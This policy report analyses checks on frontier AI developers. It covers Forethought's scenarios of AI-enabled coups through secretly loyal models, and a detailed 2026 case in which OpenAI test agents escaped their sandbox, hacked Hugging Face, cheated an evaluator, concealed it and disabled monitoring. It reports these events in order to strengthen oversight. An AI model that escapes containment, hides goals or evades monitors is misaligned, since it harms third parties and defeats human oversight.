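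| Gifts to President Trump's 2025 inauguration | $1 million each from Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, $750,000 from Microsoft | A wish for good relations | Whether the companies received anything in return |
| Funds in two dormant Meta committees | $65 million | How much Meta could spend later | Whether the threat of spending already affects legislators |

These sums are small for the industry. In the earlier example of a skipped assessment, a company with $4.6 billion in revenue earned about $38 million by releasing a model one month sooner. The $79 million total is about what such a company would earn by releasing two months sooner, so developers have reason to keep spending even if most of the money achieves nothing. But Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

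The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* prevents Congress from capping independent election spending by companies. Congress could still require every group that spends on elections to name the people and companies that originally supplied the money, including any who gave it through another corporation.

### Shared staff and dependence on suppliers

People move between developers, think tanks and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), joined Anthropic in 2025. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, later led safety work at the institute and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, lead Public First's committees for their parties.

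These moves can influence policy without anyone intending it. The law scholar James Kwak called this "cultural capture" when writing about the financial crisis. Regulators can adopt an industry's views because they share a background with people in it, admire its leaders or know them socially. None of these moves is evidence of a corrupt bargain, and the government would know much less about AI without people who have built it.

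Think tanks can have a similar effect. *Politico* reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon's funders included the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. The fellows filled a gap in expertise, but a legislator whose only AI specialist comes from one network may hear only that network's priorities.

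An outsider can test for favouritism by comparing how an official treats a former employer and its rivals when they behave similarly. Because there are so few frontier developers, this comparison will rarely be conclusive. Preventing conflicts of interest is therefore more practical than trying to prove their effect afterwards.

A state can also lose its independence by relying too heavily on a supplier. In March 2026, the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) decided to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems and allowed up to 180 days to do so. That period measures dependence better than the contract's value, which was at most $200 million over two years. A government that needs six months to replace a supplier may hesitate to fine it or halt its models.

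### How AI could help someone seize power

The state's power over AI would be most dangerous in the hands of a leader who no longer needed other people's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Advanced AI could replace the people who might refuse such orders.

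The argument is about AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. These systems would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. If they were as efficient as the human brain, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

Some of these systems might be openly loyal to a leader. An army under pressure to keep up with a rival might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. The robots might then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse.

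An AI's loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Each model would pass the loyalty to its successor, until one of them controlled military equipment. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. This supports part of the scenario, although hiding a goal in one model is easier than passing it through several generations.

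Finally, a few executives or officials might keep the most powerful model for themselves, perhaps on security grounds. They could use it to develop weapons without human staff who might report them, or to hack into military robots already in service. A small force could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. Exclusive access would also help a chief executive hide an AI system's secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

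Forethought proposes safeguards for both developers and governments. The table groups the main ones by the danger they address.

| Danger | Developers would | Governments would |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Train models to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and have independent groups test them | Ban partisan uses of government AI, and let no one direct enough military AI to stage a coup |
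| Secret loyalty | Audit models, training data and code, and secure systems even against senior executives | Employ their own technical experts, and buy military AI from several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | Share capabilities with several independent bodies, and report how they use computing power | Oversee developers closely, and avoid a single national project unless it is needed to reduce other risks |

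### Whether the danger is realistic

A coup of this kind requires several things to go wrong. Suppose there is a 60% chance that sufficiently powerful systems arrive, a 20% chance that a state then deploys them in its armed forces without effective limits, a 10% chance that somebody uses them to attempt a coup, and a 25% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.3%. Even a chance this small of a lasting dictatorship would justify inexpensive precautions, but perhaps not ones that seriously weakened a country's defences. Halving the chance of deployment without effective limits would halve the total risk, whatever the other figures were.

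The past stability of rich democracies is weaker evidence about a heavily automated state than about present ones. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990, no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But rich democracies may survive partly because too many people would refuse to join a coup. If so, AI that replaced those people would remove some of the protection.

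Competition between developers would help, because rivals could use their own systems to detect or resist an attempt to seize power. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but thinks a serious risk would remain with several. An executive or head of state might need to control only one project to act before the others noticed.

The claim about secret loyalties is difficult to test, since a clean audit could mean that a model is safe or that its loyalty is well hidden. It makes sense to start with precautions that would be useful even if the claim is wrong. An audit of training data, for instance, could also uncover tampering by a foreign spy.

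It is also debatable whether private companies should restrain elected governments at all. Forethought lists "technically enforced terms of service" among the protections that a leader could not remove alone. But a company able to disable a country's weapons would have a dangerous power, and Forethought counts the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup. Voters also cannot remove a developer's chief executive, as they can a president. A legislature should therefore set the limits on government use of AI, and officials independent of both the company and the president should control any technical means of enforcing them.

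Declining a contract is different, because the government can buy from someone else. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War tested how free a company is to decline.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the Department eventually allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

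Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was written before AI had its current capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to letting a supplier veto military operations. When the two met on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept his terms.

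Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, because using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

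Anthropic refused on 26 February, having offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this covered even work unrelated to the military, such as an army boot manufacturer using Claude to write its advertisements. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, relying on a four-page memo by his under secretary, Emil Michael. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

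Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two procurement laws, and Congress had reserved cases under one of them for the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The two courts reached nearly opposite conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the second ruling, by the D.C. Circuit.

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
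|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The president's order, the ban on contractors and a designation under a 2010 law | An exclusion from the Department's supply chain under a 2018 law |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone manipulating how a product works, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
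| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | The need for speed justified it, and any error was harmless |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

The rulings differ partly because the 2010 law defines risk more narrowly, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of that law. The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's public statements and on the memo's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but saw no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion.

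Lin and the D.C. Circuit also viewed the technical risk differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version, and that the Department could not use systems "trapped in amber". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That concern is real but applies to every supplier's models, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

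Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November, the case was still open and the exclusion under the 2018 law remained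 in force. Appeals in the two cases could take years.

### A legitimate check or a private veto

The government's best argument is that armed forces need to know a supplier will not interfere in a crisis. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. A commander in battle could hardly wait for the company's answer, so this arrangement would have come close to giving Anthropic a veto over the operation.

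But Anthropic could not have enforced that veto. Its limits were contract terms that the Department could read in advance, and it could not switch Claude off. Hegseth said the Department had many other suppliers. The government could therefore still do everything it wanted with another company's model, so it seems fairer to call Anthropic's refusal a legitimate check than a company overruling public authority. That judgement would change if the government had no real alternative to one company.

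The government was equally entitled to stop buying Claude, and Lin's ruling does not require it to keep doing so. But the government's attempt to cut Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business went much further than protecting military systems required. If Lin is right about the motive, the attempt was also an abuse of power. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned the court that the punishment could discourage open debate about the risks of AI.

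But Anthropic's refusal gave the public little protection. The company could not see how the Department used Claude, so it was unlikely to discover a breach of its terms. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of Anthropic's break with it. A developer's objection can draw attention to a dangerous use, but only a law can forbid that use for every supplier.

### Comparing the safeguards

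| Safeguard | Against captured officials | Against abusive officials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Lets the state penalise one developer without losing its services | Makes it harder to control all military AI through one company | The state can replace a supplier that objects |
| Legislative oversight | Exposes favours to companies | Sets limits on surveillance and weapons | Legislators depend on donors and party leaders |
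| Courts | Can make an agency follow the law | Can block illegal punishments | Slow, and deferential on national security |
| Disclosure of government use | Shows who wins contracts and on what terms | Shows when officials expand surveillance | Exemptions for secret work |
| Fixed terms and cooling-off periods | Reduce the pull of a future job | Make it harder to dismiss an official who resists | Narrow rules, and fewer people willing to serve |

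A backup AI supplier is useful only if it is ready when an agency needs it. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months, so an agency that starts looking for a backup after a dispute begins will be too late. Agencies could practice switching suppliers every year and report how long it took.

Using several suppliers of military AI makes it less likely that every model has a secret loyalty, but more likely that at least one does. If each of three independent suppliers had a 5% chance of providing such a model, the chance that all three did would be about 0.01%, while the chance that at least one did would be 14%, up from 5% with a single supplier. The armed forces would therefore need to limit how much equipment any one model could control. Using several suppliers would also help less if they shared training data or security software, because one attack could affect them all.

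**Legislative oversight.** Congress could settle the central question in Anthropic's dispute by deciding which forms of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons are lawful. It could also make it harder for the government to label an American company a security risk. The 2010 law requires the secretary to inform congressional committees and find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth's letters to the committees described no alternatives he had considered. A stronger law could cancel a designation after 90 days unless the government had shown its evidence to an independent official. Committees would need their own technical staff with security clearances, because they cannot easily challenge a classified claim about a model if their only advice comes from the agency or the developer.

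Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, but her final ruling took 171 days. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days, and in April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. It saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could afford to wait, but a small developer with one large government customer might have accepted the Department's terms or gone out of business.

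**Disclosure of government use.** A government can treat more as lawful than the public realises. For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret interpretation of the law. The public learned the details through a leak in 2013, and two years later an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme.

US civilian agencies publish yearly lists of how they use AI, but defence and intelligence agencies are largely exempt. Those agencies could at least publish the names of their suppliers, the standard limits in their contracts and how often they waive those limits. The federal courts already publish yearly statistics on wiretaps without identifying active investigations. Congressional committees could receive the classified details.

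A fixed term offers an official little protection if the president can dismiss them before it ends, as the president now can at most federal agencies. But the Government Accountability Office is Congress's own watchdog, and its head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. The office would be a good place for a permanent team that examines the government's AI contracts and its use of AI.

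US law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, or two years for the most senior. They can still take a job with a developer immediately and tell their colleagues there whom to contact at the agency. The two-year wait suggested for evaluators would close this gap if it also covered officials who negotiate with developers or investigate them. Officials who come from a developer should sell their shares in it. Such rules would deter some good candidates, so the government might have to pay departing specialists for part of the wait. They could spend the time teaching or working for a court, a legislature or a university.

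## One incident followed through every check

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to get an accurate result. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. The incident eventually involved almost every kind of check on a frontier developer, and enough documents are public to compare what each body knew with what it did.

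### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supplies most of the dates up to late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert in June, which OpenAI described in a longer technical report. Announcements by the attorneys general of Iowa, Alabama and California are the source for the states' first actions.

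OpenAI says only that its staff saw the first signs in "late May". The figures below count from 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet without permission, so each could be up to five days too high.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since first sign |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | 0 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the same activity, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test | 32 |
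| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after the agents overload an internal server | 40 |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, and the agents regain internet access | 43 |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | 46 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 51 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 55 |
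| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 56 |
| 3 August | Fifteen states demand transparency from OpenAI | 69 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 84 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 90 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their findings | 92 |
| Early September | California announces a formal investigation | About 100 |
| By 9 September | California says the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold | 106 |
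| 20 September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | 117 |
| 21 September | A UN scientific panel publishes a brief on the incident | 118 |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena, and reports appear of a Federal Trade Commission investigation | 127 |
| Mid-October | The commission confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | About 140 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 174 |

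The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena on 1 October and said it had served OpenAI "yesterday", meaning 30 September. The web page has a timestamp from late on 30 September, so readers can easily mistake the date of service for 29 September and the start of the investigation for August.

### Three missed chances to stop the tests

OpenAI took 55 days to understand what its staff had seen, and told the public one day later. The states made the first official demand 13 days after that, which was 69 days after the first sign. The company spent about 80% of those 69 days working out what had happened. Faster regulators could have shortened the period by at most two weeks, all of them after the break-in.

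The company had three chances to stop the tests before they hurt anyone. The first came in late May, but the team that noticed the agents' behaviour did not convey its significance to the leaders who later needed to know. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that a July audit finally revealed what the May traffic meant. That audit was probably the investigation that began on the 19th.

On 27 June the on-call staff had better information, because they traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board. They evidently also had the power to stop the test, since they considered it and decided against it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened 14 days later.

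The third chance was the security incident of 5 July. Staff removed exposed passwords, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the server, then let the tests resume. They treated it as a security fault to repair, and the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why the agents were communicating. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems three days after they regained internet access.

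Hugging Face's security team ended the intrusion into the company's systems. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it did so days before OpenAI made the connection. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the agents spent the next several days breaking further into OpenAI's network.

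OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. The company later ran the software on the records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is OpenAI's own estimate, and it assumes that staff would have responded to this alert better than they did to the one in June.

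### What the board's safety committee was told

In its public statements, OpenAI says little about the Safety and Security Committee, which has written power to halt a release. In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions and their effect on research. It later added that the committee was overseeing the review, and in an update on 28 July it promised to take the results to the committee.

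OpenAI has not published when the committee first heard of the incident, whether it asked for a halt, or what it decided after the review. The leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board, so the committee probably heard nothing useful before 19 July and could not have corrected the mistake before then.

Because the record is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee did its job afterwards. It may have insisted on the August pause over management's objections, or management may have chosen the pause and told the committee later. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the dates of the briefings and any instructions the committee gave, which would not help an attacker.

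### The five conditions, check by check

In the table, "time" means that the body had a chance to act before the break-in on 11 July, and "consequences" means that its actions affected OpenAI.

| Check | Information | Authority | Independence | Time | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's engineers and security staff | Partial, split between teams | Yes, over the tests | No | Yes | Stopped the tests on 19 July |
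| Safety and Security Committee | Known briefings came afterwards | Unclear for internal tests | Partial | Probably not | Not public |
| METR and Redwood Research | After the event | To publish, not to stop | Partial, since OpenAI engaged them | No | Public criticism |
| California's emergency services office | SB 53 required no report | None to halt a test | Yes | No | None |
| State attorneys general | After disclosure, and disputed in California | To investigate and sue | Yes | No | Subpoenas, a lawsuit |
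| Federal Trade Commission | After disclosure | To investigate and bring cases | Partial, since the president can dismiss its members | No | Subpoenas |
| California's legislature | After disclosure | To change the law | Yes | No | A new bill |
| Courts | Once California sued | To order changes | Yes | No | No ruling yet |
| UN scientific panel | After disclosure | Advice only | Yes | No | A published warning |

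None of the bodies had all five. OpenAI's staff were the only ones with time to prevent the break-in, but they were also the least independent. Whistleblower protection could hardly have made up for this in May, because engineers cannot report a danger they do not recognise.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. They and OpenAI published separate reports on the same day, 36 days after the company's disclosure. The METR and Redwood report gave outsiders a second account of why the agents had misbehaved. Their investigation could not prevent anything, and a later one would again depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

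### Why SB 53 did not require a report

KQED gives two reasons why California's law did not cover the incident. It caused no death, injury or catastrophe, and the law excludes some behaviour during safety tests. The second reason seems weaker, because that exclusion is in the law's category on deception and covers tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The UN panel also reported that agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. A regulator could at least have asked whether this deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

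State officials nevertheless said the incident did not meet the threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI or Hugging Face could still have reported it voluntarily, because Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, runs a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the account KQED quotes includes neither the dates nor the names of those authorities.

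The case changed several positions on SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September he argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August the company asked the state to expand the law's safeguards.

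Legislators moved more slowly than the governor. They questioned company executives at a hearing in October (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). AB 1, the bill to put evaluators inside developers, followed on 7 December, 139 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

### What officials did instead

Officials had no incident report to work from, so they used general powers. The 15 states, led by Iowa, told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). This was a useful first step because it took little effort and guarded against the loss of evidence. Three weeks later, 34 days after the disclosure, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued its subpoena. California served one after 71 days and sued after 118.

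California's complaint alleges nondisclosure, which is more serious than delay. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents, and the larger number might never have come out without a subpoena. Some incidents may have been trivial, and the two counts may use different definitions, so a court would need to see the list.

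The lawsuit's defendants include both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to restrain the company on safety. The case could therefore bring out what the Foundation's committee knew.

If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties under the unfair competition law would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. A court order to change how the company runs its tests would matter far more, and having to surrender profits might too.

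The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is broader because it covers several developers. The commission began it in the summer and confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later in the month demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Its power over deceptive practices lets it address only indirectly whether a test was safe to run.

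The commission could ease suspicions about the inquiry's political timing by publishing which incidents prompted which demands.

### Whether OpenAI's pauses show that its own checks improved

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 19 July and restricted access to the research model mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced the two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Eight days later, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

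The second major pause is better evidence of a change. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In May, its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and the tests had continued. In September, OpenAI responded to a similar sign by halting far more valuable work for 11 days.

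OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a test continued until somebody decided to stop it. If the new rule had applied on 27 June and staff had classed the alert as severe, they would have had to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. The company has also built a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it would not have helped in June because nobody gave that order.

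By September, however, OpenAI was under investigation in at least two states, and a second break-in would have been disastrous for it. The September pause shows that the company can stop when the pressure to do so is high. It is weaker evidence that staff would stop in a quieter year, with a rival about to release a better model.

### How one disclosure led to others

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins by its own models, but missed a fourth. In late July, KQED listed Meta among the developers that had disclosed nothing similar. By 26 August, Axios had reported that Meta had also disclosed a case.

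KQED reported that no law then in force required developers to publish such incidents, so the sequence is good evidence that one company's disclosure can prompt another's. Anthropic learned what to look for, and admitting to the same problem carried less stigma once a rival had done so. The sequence does not prove that Anthropic would otherwise have stayed silent, or show whether other developers searched, found similar incidents and kept them to themselves.

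OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it and has since faced subpoenas, a federal inquiry and a lawsuit. Another developer might conclude that silence is safer. Prosecutors can reduce that risk by treating a prompt and complete report as a reason for leniency and reserving the harshest penalties for concealment. If California's account is correct, OpenAI would deserve credit for its quick announcement in July, but not for the incidents it left out.

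### Which single change would have helped most

Three changes might have made a difference: a lower reporting threshold, an evaluator inside the company, and a rule requiring staff to notify the board. If the lower threshold and the notification rule both applied whenever a model under test reached the internet without permission, the company would have to tell the state within 15 days, as under SB 53, and staff would have to tell the board's committee within 72 hours.

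| Change | Deadline if the late May signs counted | Deadline if only the 5 July incident counted | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the state | 10 to 15 June, at least 26 days before the break-in | 20 July, nine days after it | Ask questions, but not order a halt |
| Notice to the board's committee | 29 May to 3 June, at least 38 days before | 8 July, three days before | Press management to stop, and possibly require it |
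| Embedded evaluator | No deadline, since it would depend on what the evaluator noticed | No deadline | Warn management, the committee and, if its terms allow, the public |

**A lower reporting threshold** would have given the state an official record and made it harder for OpenAI to leave incidents out. It probably would not have prevented the attack, because California's office would have had to recognise in a short report what OpenAI's engineers had missed in the full logs, and the office had no power to stop the test. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would solve late reporting but neither of these problems. Other developers would have benefited most, if the state had warned them by June that agents were escaping in this way.

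**An embedded evaluator** would have had a better chance of understanding the signs and would not have needed to spot one message among thousands. Asking in May which tests ran without the reasoning monitor would have revealed the gap that OpenAI discovered in July. But a handful of evaluators can easily miss one test among many, and the team that saw the May activity was already inside the company. OpenAI would also have had to act on the evaluator's warning.

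A board notification rule would have helped most, because OpenAI already had people who could see the problem and people who could stop the tests, but the information did not reach the board. The rule would have to be triggered by a simple fact, such as unauthorised internet access, so that staff could not decide that an event was too minor to mention. The test should also remain paused until someone outside the research team approves a restart.

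The restart in early July shows why. If it had required approval from the committee's chair, a computer scientist, he could have asked whether any other team had seen agents reach the internet. An honest answer would have connected the May signs to the July incident before the agents reached Hugging Face. A three-day wait would have delayed work far less than the 25 days of pauses that OpenAI imposed in August and September.

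Notifying the committee could still have failed. The committee might have accepted an assurance that staff had fixed the server, as the security leaders did. Its power over internal tests is also uncertain, so the rule would need to state that it can order a halt. If the 80 incidents in California's complaint had occurred over six months, the committee would have received about three notices a week, too many for part-time directors without technical staff.

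Such a rule also cannot rely on automatic alerts alone. According to Boone's account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported agents in October that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that adopts the rule should therefore keep its logs where the agents cannot change them, and have someone compare the logs every month with the notices the committee received.
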